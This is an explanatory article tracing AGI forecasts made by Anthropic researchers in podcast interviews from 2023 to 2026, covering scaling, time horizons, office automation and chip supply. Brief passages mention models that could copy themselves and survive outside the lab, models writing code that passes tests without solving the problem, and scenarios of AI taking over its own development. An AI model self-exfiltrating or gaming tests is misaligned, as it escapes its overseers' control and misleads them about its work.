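# AGI timelines stated by Anthropic researchers in podcast interviews, 2023–2026

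## The speakers, their milestones and the first forecasts, 2023–2024

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company best known for its Claude family of language models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, was vice president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until he and his sister Daniela left in 2021 to co-found Anthropic, according to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*. Since 2023, he and several colleagues have said in podcast interviews, often hours long, when they expect AI to match or exceed people. Their forecasts deserve attention because they work with models before outsiders see them. Their company also raises money on the promise of those models, so it is important to check exactly what they said.

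### People and terms

Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his research on how models improve with size underlies much of what the others say about dates. Jack Clark is a co-founder, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken are researchers whose joint appearance on the Dwarkesh Podcast led to headlines such as Windows Central's *Anthropic researchers say next-generation AI models will reduce humans to "meat robots"*. Amanda Askell and Chris Olah, who is also a co-founder, joined Amodei on Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024. In *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Fridman introduces Askell as a researcher who works on Claude's character and personality, and Olah as a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network.

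Most hosts ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The speakers rarely define it the same way, so a date means little without knowing which milestone it refers to. Amodei dislikes the term and told Fridman that it resembles "supercomputer" in 1995, when computers kept getting faster but nobody could point to the day the first supercomputer arrived. He prefers "powerful AI", a much more demanding milestone that he described in an October 2024 essay.

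The forecasts rely heavily on scaling, which means training bigger networks on more data for longer. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and researchers call its average error the loss. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as the model, the data and the computing power grow together. The relation is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in scale cuts the loss by about the same proportion. Amodei compared the three ingredients to reagents in a chemical reaction. If only one is added, the reaction stops when the others run out.

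Reinforcement learning (RL) is a different kind of training, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. It works best where a computer can check the result, as in code and mathematics. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person needs.

Several of the later forecasts concern automated AI research, in which AI systems do the engineering and research that improve AI. Its end point is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors (Fortune, 2026, reporting on an Anthropic document that Clark co-wrote).

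### August 2023: an hour's conversation

In the August 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He said a model that still seems "like a generally well educated human" after about an hour of conversation could arrive in two or three years, which would be between August 2025 and August 2026.

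This is a test of how a model comes across in conversation. Amodei added that a model might pass it without being existentially dangerous, without being able to take over most AI research and without seriously changing the economy. He said those thresholds would come at various later times and called the picture after the first one murky. He dated only the first, but a few minutes earlier he had gone through a similar list and said he suspected that everything on it would arrive within a few years.

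Patel found it odd that a model could pass for an educated person but not replace one at work. Amodei replied partly that beating the average person at every task isn't enough for AI research, which needs a model good enough to speed up the thousand or so best experts. A model could sound educated long before it did that. (Later speakers often put a number on such a speed-up, and it matters whether they mean faster coding, faster research labor or faster AI progress as a whole.) Amodei also pointed to what economists call diffusion, the spread of a capability into actual use. Anthropic's customers had chatbots that could in principle do part of a company's work, but fitting them into the company took time, and most customers were nowhere near using them efficiently.

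When Patel asked what salary Claude would earn as an Anthropic employee, Amodei compared the Claude of that time to an intern in most areas, but a savant in a few, where it was perhaps better than anyone in the building. He thought the comparison was shaky because a chatbot answers only one or a few questions and has no long life of prior experience to draw on. That lack of experience is now usually discussed in terms of continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job over months. Patel also pointed out that models tended to lose track of extended tasks. Amodei expected RL to fix this without much extra computing power.

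Amodei based his forecast of two or three years partly on the smoothness of the scaling laws, which he called an empirical fact without a satisfying explanation. He also saw no area in which the models had stopped improving. Mathematics and programming had once looked like exceptions, but the 2023 generation had begun to learn both. The tasks that models still failed at no longer seemed to him different in kind from the ones they could do.

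Amodei thought money was driving most of the acceleration. Patel guessed that the leading models of the day had cost about $100 million, and Amodei agreed with the order of magnitude. He expected spending on the largest models to rise by a factor of about 100, to around $10 billion, while chips got faster and more researchers worked on improving the algorithms. He presented this as a forecast of what the economy would do if left to itself, not as a recommendation.

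Amodei acknowledged a gap in the argument. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not when it will learn arithmetic or start to write working code, which can happen abruptly. He compared this to weather, where the averages are predictable but a particular day is not. The milestone, "seems like an educated person for an hour", is an ability, so the smooth curves support the date only when combined with a judgment about what a lower loss will bring. He also said that the loss curves were starting to bend, though practical performance kept rising. He guessed that the last small gains in prediction might matter most, perhaps marking the difference between a physics paper by Einstein and one by some other physicist.

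He thought the main thing that could stop the forecast from coming true was a company, the industry or a government deciding to slow development for safety reasons. Developers could also run out of data or computing power, though he would not bet on either. The architecture could be wrong, but that seemed unlikely now that transformers, the standard design, could look far back in a text, which older networks could not do. If none of these explained a failure, he would blame next-word prediction itself. The few words that matter for really good programming are rare, and training might give them too little weight compared with common ones. Developers would then have to rely on reinforcement learning, which would slow them down because somebody has to design the reward. "We could hit a wall tomorrow," he said, but he made clear that he would be surprised.

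Patel also asked whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, made sense to him. He accepted the basic logic and expected models to first raise people's productivity, then equal it, and at some point become the main contributors to scientific progress. But he distrusted any precise mathematical version of the story. He said progress was on a "metaphorical exponential" and would be fast and messy.

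His past experience gave him reasons for that caution. After GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, he had thought that language models had already captured the essence of language and that RL might be a better use of effort than more scaling. Scaling then kept improving the models. He had also expected the range of human intelligence to be narrow, so that a model would pass from the village idiot to Einstein almost at once. Instead, models were near or above human level at some kinds of constrained writing but made silly mistakes in simple proofs. If progress is this uneven, "human level" has no single date, so he had to name a test before he could answer Patel.

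He gave no probability for his forecast of two or three years, but he did give a rough one for a separate danger. The week before, he had told the US Senate that models might enable large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. He told Patel that this was not certain and could be 50-50.

### 2024: powerful AI gets a definition and a date

On April 12, 2024, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein released an interview titled *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* on The Ezra Klein Show. According to the episode notes, Amodei believes that AI is on the steep part of an exponential curve. The notes also mention a horizon of about two years, but that is Klein's impression of what people who build AI tell him, not a forecast by Amodei.

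Amodei gave Klein a range of years, starting in 2025, for when models might reach level 4 on Anthropic's scale of AI safety levels (ASL). The scale ranks models by danger and borrows from the biosafety levels of virology labs. Amodei placed the models of the day at level 2. Level 4 models would greatly strengthen a state's ability to do harm, or be autonomous enough to copy themselves and survive outside the lab. This Week Health's headline, *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year...*, included only the start of that range. A model could reach level 4 without matching people at most work, so the range is a poor substitute for an AGI forecast.

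The definition came six months later, in writing. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, set out what he meant by powerful AI:

- It is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It has everything a person working remotely can use (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet) and handles it all more skillfully than the most capable people.
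- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and works through them alone, asking for clarification as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can run robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase still in use in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that month that powerful AI might be one to two years away.

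The essay addresses timing in a single sentence, which says that powerful AI might arrive "as early as 2026" but might also take far longer. Amodei then set the question aside to discuss the five to ten years after powerful AI exists. That period is his estimate of how long the benefits would take, above all in biology and medicine, not a forecast of when powerful AI would arrive.

Fridman pressed Amodei for a date in November 2024. Amodei first said that he was "not at all confident" and predicted that people on Twitter would cut out the caveat and repeat the date for two years. He then said that models had been at the level of a high school student two years earlier and an undergraduate the year before, and were now starting to reach PhD level. Missing abilities, such as using a computer, were being added. He said that just eyeballing that rate gives powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, but called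 the method "totally unscientific".

He added more caveats after giving the number. Data could run out, companies might fail to build large enough clusters of chips, or a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply. He did not fully believe the straight-line extrapolation, and he thought the most likely outcome was a "mild delay" relative to it, though he could not say how long. He could still imagine worlds in which it took a hundred years, but he thought the number of such worlds was shrinking fast. So 2026 or 2027 was his extrapolation if nothing went wrong, and his central guess was somewhat later. Fridman's episode opens with a clip of this passage that includes the hundred years but leaves out his lack of confidence, the word "unscientific" and the mild delay.

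He said the best models' scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering tasks, had risen from 3 or 4% at the start of 2024 to about 50% in October, and he guessed they would reach 90% within another year. He estimated that the leading companies were spending roughly $1 billion per model, give or take a factor of three. He expected this to rise to a few billion in 2025 and perhaps above $10 billion in 2026, and said the industry had ambitions to build $100 billion clusters in 2027. He saw no ceiling to scaling below human level.

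The progression from high school to PhD level mostly reflects knowledge and the ability to answer hard questions. Powerful AI, as Amodei had defined it a month earlier, must also work alone for weeks, which that comparison doesn't measure. SWE-bench comes closer because it uses real programming tasks, but a jump from 3% to 50% on one benchmark is a weak basis for predicting progress in every field with a Nobel Prize. Amodei granted that one could quibble with the comparison. He also told Fridman that scaling laws are regularities he would bet on, not laws of the universe.

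Amodei guessed that by 2026 or 2027 AI would probably be able to do the kind of task that most coders do, if that task is defined narrowly as writing code. He expected programming to change especially fast because programmers work closely with the people who build AI, and because a model can run its code, check the result and try again. He still thought programmers would keep a huge role for the next two to four years, because when AI does 80% of the job, people concentrate on the rest, such as the overall design.

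He was more skeptical about AI that improves AI than his dates might suggest. He argued that faster hardware takes a long time to make, that complicated systems like living cells require experiments however clever one is, and that institutions are slow. He was objecting to the view, which he admitted to caricaturing, that models will build faster models and every possible technology will exist five days after the first model surpasses people. But he also thought economists who expect big changes to take 50 or 100 years were too pessimistic, and his instinct was five or ten.

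Askell followed him on the same episode. In her first fifty minutes she talked about Claude's character, prompt writing and training methods, and gave no date for AGI. She came closest to a forecast when she said that the models were not yet smart enough to cause problems and that her work would probably become more stressful as they improved.

Amodei's forecasts of "two or three years" in August 2023 and "2026 or 2027" in November 2024 refer to different milestones, so the later years alone don't show that his forecast slipped. The 2023 milestone is a model that passes for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. The 2024 milestone is a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners and works alone for weeks, in millions of copies. A model could meet the first and fall far short of the second. Amodei said in 2023 that it might not even be able to take over most AI research. The two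 windows overlap from the start of 2026 to that August, even though the second milestone is much harder, so if anything he had become more optimistic about the speed of progress in the fifteen months between the interviews.

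## 2025: forecasts for software agents and office work

In March 2025, Anthropic adopted Amodei's date as its official forecast. In a written submission on the government's AI action plan, it told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027". The submission cited *Machines of Loving Grace*, which had given 2026 only as an early possibility. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization whose blog quotes the submission, knew of no other AI company with an official forecast. Redwood also reports that Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held roughly this view.

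Two months after the submission, on May 22, 2025, Douglas and Bricken returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast and made predictions that are much easier to check. Patel pressed them for specific tasks and deadlines, and Bricken said to "hold us accountable."

### Why they expected agents to work

Douglas said the biggest change in a year was that reinforcement learning on language models had "finally worked". With the right feedback, he said, it could bring a model to the reliability and performance of a human expert. He thought this had been shown conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics. Models could handle very hard problems, but they hadn't yet shown that they could work for long stretches as agents, taking many actions in a row to complete a task. He expected much better evidence of that by the end of 2025.

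Earlier training from feedback relied on people choosing the better of two answers, but people are poor judges and tend, for example, to favor longer answers. Automatic checks on mathematics and code are far more reliable, though models sometimes write code that passes a test without solving the problem. This reliability is largely why coding improved before other kinds of work.

Douglas had changed his mind since March 2024, when he still worked at Google. In the interview *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, Patel asked him why agents hadn't taken off, and Douglas blamed a lack of "nines of reliability", as in 99% or 99.9%. If each step of a task succeeds 90% of the time and one failure ruins the whole, a ten-step task succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A small gain in reliability at each step could therefore make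 a useless agent useful quite suddenly.

By May 2025 he thought reliability was probably not the bottleneck. Agents coped with hard problems that were well defined, but struggled when they lacked context, had to change many files at once or had to explore before they knew what to do. He now thought the main question was whether someone could supply a good feedback loop. Bricken still thought reliability was the bottleneck.

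Patel doubted that RL was adding anything new, citing a Tsinghua University paper which found that a model without this training could answer questions just as well given enough tries. Douglas replied that the models in that paper had probably received little RL compared with their original training, though he wasn't sure how much. He added that DeepMind's systems for Go and chess had used RL to go well beyond human ability. He also saw a lot of room for growth, because companies had so far used very little computing power for RL. Patel recalled Amodei putting spending on RL at about $1 million, compared with hundreds of millions for base models.

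Patel asked why language models would become general assistants when those game-playing systems never had. Douglas answered that a model must succeed occasionally before it can learn from success. Every game of Go has a winner, so there is always a reward to learn from, but a system that knows nothing about the world may never succeed at a real work task. A language model has read enough to solve some real tasks from the start, and RL can build on those.

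Douglas saw no difference in principle between coding and using a computer as an office worker does, by looking at the screen and clicking. In his view, models could already read and reason about images, and the only difference was that feedback was slightly harder to arrange. He argued that agents were bad at using computers this way because the companies had put their people on coding, which was more valuable and easier to make progress on. He added that researchers respect a model that beats them at competition mathematics and don't much care whether it can build a spreadsheet.

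The argument depends on how far feedback can be extended to tasks that have no correct answer. When Patel asked for public evidence, Douglas cited an OpenAI study in which doctors wrote criteria for marking answers to medical questions and models applied them. As a rule of thumb, if a person off the street could apply the criteria, a model probably could too. He admitted that work requiring expertise or taste to judge was harder, so he thought AI would help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-worthy novel. He also expected this unevenness across tasks to fade as companies trained on more kinds of task, as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

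### The predictions and their deadlines

All the answers below are Douglas's, with Bricken broadly agreeing.

| Task | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of competent independent work | Between the end of 2025 and May 2026 | Yes |
| Three edits in a row to a photo in Photoshop | May 2026 | "Totally" |
| Booking a flight | May 2026 | "Yeah, totally" |
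| Doing someone's taxes | May 2026 | It could click through the software, but nobody should trust it much |
| Expense reports from receipts | End of 2026 | "Absolutely" |
| Pointing out where it is unsure | End of 2026 | Yes, though "somewhat tricky" |
| Taxes, including a search of the inbox for receipts | End of 2026 | If someone at a lab cares enough to train for it |

The engineering prediction came true, at least on the best-known measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it estimates each model's time horizon by fitting a logistic curve. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, or the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks.

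According to the blog emptysqua.re, the horizon was 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3, both released before the interview. It was around 12 hours, longer than a working day, for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, three months before the deadline.

Douglas was more or less forecasting that a known trend would continue. METR had found in its original paper that horizons doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate they would have grown from o3's two hours to about seven by May 2026, but progress turned out to be faster.

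The 12-hour figure is also rough. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6 between about 5 and 28 hours. The doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis. Even five hours would satisfy the "couple of hours" in Douglas's prediction, though it would fall short of a full day.

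Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model's horizon can rise from one end of that range to the other without the model improving much. This doesn't explain the rise from two hours to twelve, which lies outside that range. A more practical objection is that a model with a 50% horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and few managers would leave an engineer with that failure rate unsupervised.

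The Photoshop and flight predictions are harder to score because METR's horizons come from software tasks, and neither Patel nor Douglas said how often an agent had to succeed. A single success would have been a very easy test, since Bricken said an agent in an internal demonstration had already planned a camping trip and navigated a US government booking site. Douglas said he would be extremely surprised and would lengthen his timeline if there were no reasonably robust computer-use agents by May 2026. He allowed one exception, that everyone might simply have kept working on software.

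Douglas hedged similarly on taxes, repeatedly answering that an agent would manage them "if someone cares about it". Patel told him that this wasn't a real prediction. He took it to mean that even at the end of 2026 a model might need specific training for each job, and Douglas didn't really deny it. In an essay the next month, Patel (2025) nevertheless credited the pair with forecasting that an agent would do the whole tax job by the end of 2026, from the receipts to the submitted form. The forecast in the transcript is more hedged. Douglas was less guarded about expense reports and flagging uncertainty, and the deadline for both is the end of this month, December 2026.

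### Office work, with or without further progress

Late in the interview, Douglas said he felt it was almost guaranteed that AI would provide "a drop-in white collar worker" within five years. He thought it very likely within two, which means by May 2027.

Nolan's Fortune article *Anthropic researchers predict a 'pretty terrible decade' for humans* (2025) printed this as "a drop in white-collar workers". The missing hyphen changes the meaning from an AI system that can take an employee's place to a fall in the number of employees. Douglas did worry about job losses, but the headline's "terrible decade" was a scenario in which AI automates desk work well before robotics and biology catch up. He described it so that governments could avoid it.

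Bricken then said we should still expect the tasks in white-collar jobs to be automated within five years, by May 2030, even if AI progress stopped completely and the models turned out to lack general intelligence. Companies could teach the models one task at a time if they had to. Douglas agreed that the algorithms of 2025 were sufficient, provided someone collected enough data of the right kind. The economic reasoning is that a company pays once to collect the data for a job, and every copy of the model can then do that job, while salaries have to be paid every year.

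Asked what this data would be, Douglas imagined training a model on recordings of people's screens at work. The model could then attempt much longer tasks, which can have rewards that are easy to judge, such as whether a website works or makes money. He conceded that some feedback can't be hurried, because a biology experiment has to wait for cells to grow.

Patel rejected the claim in his June essay, writing that if progress stalled, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, and rated them five out of ten on short, text-only tasks. He attributed this to their lack of continual learning. His human editors had become very good by noticing their own mistakes and learning what his audience liked, whereas a model retained nothing from one session to the next. He compared this to teaching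 the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing written notes to the next.

Douglas and Bricken had heard a version of this objection during the interview. Bricken replied that people underestimate how much they have to be shown, and that users often give models too little context. Douglas expected models to start learning on the job within a year or two. He wasn't sure whether written notes would be enough or whether the model itself would have to change.

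Bricken and Patel disagreed partly because Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about jobs. Patel accepted that AI could do many subtasks fairly well but argued that an employer would still need a person to coordinate them. This seems right to me, though it leaves open how many people an employer would need once AI did most of the subtasks.

Patel himself gave a 50% chance that an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and the same chance that one would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

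Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the essay that people may also learn at work through something like RL, by noticing what went well and adjusting. He said that AI does the same thing less efficiently, but that the gap was already narrowing. He thought most agents failed for simpler reasons, such as getting confused. But he shared Patel's doubt that AI could automate office work on a massive scale without further progress.

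Patel sharpened the objection in a December 2025 essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that if AI were close to learning as people do, companies would have little reason to train skills into it in advance. Their efforts to do so suggested to him that AI that could learn this way was still some way off.

Nobody can test Bricken's claim directly, because progress didn't stall. The evidence since then fits Douglas's account of why agents fail better than it fits his confidence about office work. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. By then, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a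 Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

Models did less well at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Douglas had said feedback would be hard to supply for such tasks, and many office jobs include some of them.

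Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier tried agents on its own staff's work. Claude Opus 4.5 used supplied data to write an article that looked fine but had so many problems that the author would rather have started again. He gave AI a 5% chance of managing the task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029. Much stronger models have come out since that test.

### A shortage of chips

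Even if the models were good enough, there might not be enough chips to run them. Patel put the world's supply at the equivalent of 10 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, rising to 100 million by 2028. By some estimates an H100 performs about as many calculations as a human brain, which would allow 100 million AI workers in 2028.

In a different calculation, Douglas said an H100 could perhaps run a mid-sized model at 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, and Patel mentioned a paper that put human thought at about 10. At those rates, one chip would match 100 people, and 100 million chips would match 10 billion. Moments earlier, however, Douglas had said to expect perhaps tens of millions of geniuses in 2028. The two figures differ by a factor of hundreds, and the result depends mostly on how large a model the work requires. He still thought a severe shortage was highly likely in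 2027 and 2028, but expected it to delay things only for a while.

He was more concerned about what happens after that. Companies can dramatically increase their computing power for only a few more years, so he thought AGI would probably either arrive this decade or become much less likely in any given year afterward.

### Douglas's other dates

Douglas also appeared on Redpoint's podcast around the release of Claude 4 in May 2025. TubeGraph's machine-written summary of the episode contains errors (it has him predicting in 2025 what would happen "by the end of 2024"), so it indicates his views but not his exact words. According to the summary, he expected drop-in remote workers by 2027, and AI capable of automating any white-collar job by 2027 or 2028, or at least by the end of the decade. He also expected agents that fill out forms and navigate the internet to be common by the end of 2026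 at the latest.

According to the summary, he also said that AI made engineers about 1.5 times as fast in areas they knew and up to five times as fast in unfamiliar ones. AI progress as a whole would speed up by less, because research also depends on ideas and experiments. He expected agents to propose novel research ideas within two years. Asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years, he called it very plausible, though his own timeline was perhaps a year slower.

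By October 2025 his dates had changed little. The show notes for The MAD Podcast's *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth* (2025) give his view as possibly two to three years until AI matches people on most tasks done at a computer, or between October 2027 and October 2028. The notes also mention 30-hour coding sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure is how long the model kept running, not its time horizon, which METR put at just under two hours.

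These dates fit poorly with the company's forecast. Anthropic officially expected AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners by early 2027, while Douglas, one of its researchers, said in October that AI might need until late 2027 or 2028 to reach the easier milestone of matching ordinary people at most computer work. Part of the gap may reflect different levels of confidence, since in May Douglas had called a drop-in worker "very likely" by mid-2027, which leaves room for an earlier arrival. But his October range starts months after Anthropic's ends, and Clark had reaffirmed the company's view only a few weeks before.

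## 2026: one to three years, and AI that does AI research

In January 2026, Amodei spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The Forum later released the session on its podcast, Radio Davos. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, asked Amodei whether he stood by his 2025 prediction that a model would be able to do everything a person can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields, by 2026 or 2027. He said he didn't think the prediction would turn out to be "that far off".

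In 2024 he had told Fridman that he was eyeballing a trend, but in Davos he described a mechanism in which models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next models, which are better at both, and so on. Some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought a model might do "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work from start to finish in six to twelve months (July 2026 to January 2027).

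He was less sure about the rest of the loop, because AI can't speed up every part of it. Chips take time to make and models take time to train. He could easily see the whole thing taking a few years, but found it very hard to see it taking longer. Later in the session he said AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, "maybe a little longer".

Hassabis kept to his forecast of a 50% chance that AI would have all the cognitive abilities of a human by the end of the decade. He agreed that coding and mathematics were easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, while checking a prediction in chemistry or physics may require an experiment. He thought finding the right question or hypothesis was much harder than solving an existing problem, and that one or two ingredients might still be missing.

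Amodei traced their disagreement to how fast the loop closes on coding. Hassabis raised the more basic difficulty that closing the loop in messier fields might itself require AGI. If so, the loop can't produce AGI in those fields. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline because it would leave more time to prepare.

Later that month, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be "considerably further out". He also wrote that it might be only one to two years until one generation of AI builds the next by itself.

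### How sure he was in February

Amodei explained these dates at much greater length in February 2026, when he returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast for the episode *We are near the end of the exponential*. The title is Amodei's phrase, and he seems to have meant that the models' steady improvement would soon lead to powerful AI. He was surprised that so few people had noticed. He said the technology had advanced roughly as he expected in 2023, give or take a year or two, though he hadn't foreseen how much of the progress would be in coding.

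He attached different levels of confidence to different forecasts:

| Forecast | Date implied | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A country of geniuses in a data center within ten years | By early 2036 | 90%, and later in the interview "99%, 95%" |
| The same in one to two years, "maybe more like one to three" | Early 2027 to early 2029 | A hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing" |
| Software engineering from end to end in one or two years | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Very confident, barring outside shocks |
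| Continual learning in the next year or two | By early 2028 | "A good chance" |
| Trillions of dollars in AI revenue | Before 2030 | Hard for him to see it not happening |

It isn't clear whether the 50/50 estimate applies to two years or three. He also said he had "very high conviction" that powerful AI would come within a few years and a hunch that it would take one or two. He repeated his older guess of 2026, maybe 2027, and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. His February range therefore runs up to two years past Anthropic's official forecast of late 2026 or early 2027, which Patel quoted to him. The range is close to what he told Fridman in 2024, when he extrapolated to 2026 or 2027 and expected a mild delay.

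Amodei reached 90% by setting aside about 5% for events that could delay everything by ten years, such as turmoil inside several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. He set aside another 5% for the possibility that AI never fully masters tasks whose results are hard to check. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel.

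The second 5% reflects reinforcement learning's need for results that can be checked. A novel can't be scored with automated tests the way code can, and a plan for a Mars mission can be tried for real only once. For such tasks, AI has to apply what it learned from other tasks. Amodei said Anthropic was already seeing substantial transfer of this kind, so he was almost sure it would be enough.

Patel thought that people get good at both kinds of task, and that someone who really believed in this transfer wouldn't make so much of the distinction. He also pointed out that software engineering includes work that no test can check, such as writing a long memo about a company's direction. Amodei replied that such memos were the company's job, not the engineer's. But when Patel later asked whether "end to end" included setting technical direction and understanding the context of a problem, Amodei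 said, "I mean all of that."

That answer makes the coding forecast bolder than it first looks, because tests can show that a program works but not that it was the right program to write. His most confident short-term forecast therefore depends partly on the kind of transfer he was less sure about. That dependence may also explain why he said six to twelve months in Davos and one or two years a few weeks later, since the Davos version allowed for "most" of an engineer's work.

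### Can AI do a job without learning on it?

Patel repeated his 2025 objection that models don't learn on the job. He asked when an AI would match a video editor who had spent six months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei said the country of geniuses would do this by using a computer as a person does. It would watch Patel's earlier interviews, study his past edits, read what people posted about the show and ask his staff questions. He thought the immediate obstacle was reliability at using a computer. Scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months.

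Patel objected that even on a text-only task such as picking clips from a transcript, where a model might do a seven-out-of-ten job, he couldn't help it improve the way he could help an employee.

Amodei answered with the example of coding. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context, the text it can consider at once, and starts work. Few people complained to him that Claude lacked a year's experience at the company. Patel replied that coding is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is already written down, which isn't true of most jobs.

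Amodei conceded that learning in context was a little weaker and shorter-term than human learning. But he said a context of a million tokens holds what a person would need days or weeks to read, and training gives models far broader knowledge than anyone has. He thought the two together might be enough for a country of geniuses and would at least generate trillions of dollars, and that longer contexts would help further. Patel noted that context lengths had barely grown in about two years and that models got worse when the text was very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem of training on longer contexts and finding the memory to serve them.

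Patel also returned to his argument that companies wouldn't train skills into models in advance if the models learned as people do, this time drawing on Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (RL). Amodei compared the environments that companies build for this training to the text used for early language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to do tasks it hadn't been trained to do. He expected RL to generalize in the same way as the range of tasks widened.

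Amodei admitted he was still puzzled that models train on trillions of words, far more than any person encounters. His tentative answer was that training does some of what evolution did for the human brain, since a model, unlike a baby, starts from random numbers. Even if that is right, it explains only why models need so much data and doesn't show that a trained model can learn a new job as an employee does. His evidence for that came mainly from coding, where Patel's point about written records is strongest.

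### Is diffusion an excuse?

Patel said people blame slow diffusion when a model can't do something, which he called "cope". He argued that AI should be easier to bring into a company than a new employee, because it can read all of the company's messages in minutes and share what it learns with its copies. An employer who has vetted one copy has also vetted them all. Yet companies spend more than $50 trillion a year on human wages.

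Amodei replied that large organizations take time to adopt even a product that is easy to install. Lawyers and security staff must approve it, executives must justify the cost, and managers must roll it out to thousands of developers. Startups therefore adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months before a large food company would. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast".

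Amodei's evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. That is good evidence that companies adopt AI quickly, but it doesn't show whether slow adoption or the models' own weaknesses held back the rest of the economy. Amodei didn't claim that slow adoption was the only obstacle. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," he said, adding that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know.

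### Why not buy more computing power?

Patel's third challenge was that if Amodei really expected a country of geniuses within a few years, he should want the biggest data centers he could get, yet Anthropic was buying more cautiously than some competitors.

Amodei answered that data centers take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to commit to them well before it knows what it will earn. The company began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualized revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a year). If that kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could then sign up for $1 trillion of computing power a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract.

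If revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027, a quarter of the annual bill. If the tenfold growth arrived a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill. But if the company bought too little, it would lose some customers and profit and still stay in business.

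Patel said he would happily pay $5 trillion for an actual country of geniuses. If banks and drug companies didn't want to hire the geniuses, they could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei responded that research has diminishing returns, so $1 trillion a year might not buy much more progress than $300 billion. He added that the world couldn't produce as many chips as Patel's argument required, and that if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, a company that had bet on the earlier date would be bankrupt by then.

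He was also unsure how soon revenue would follow the technology. He thought it could take one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. In the slowest case he found plausible, the geniuses would arrive in 2028 and revenue would reach trillions of dollars by 2030.

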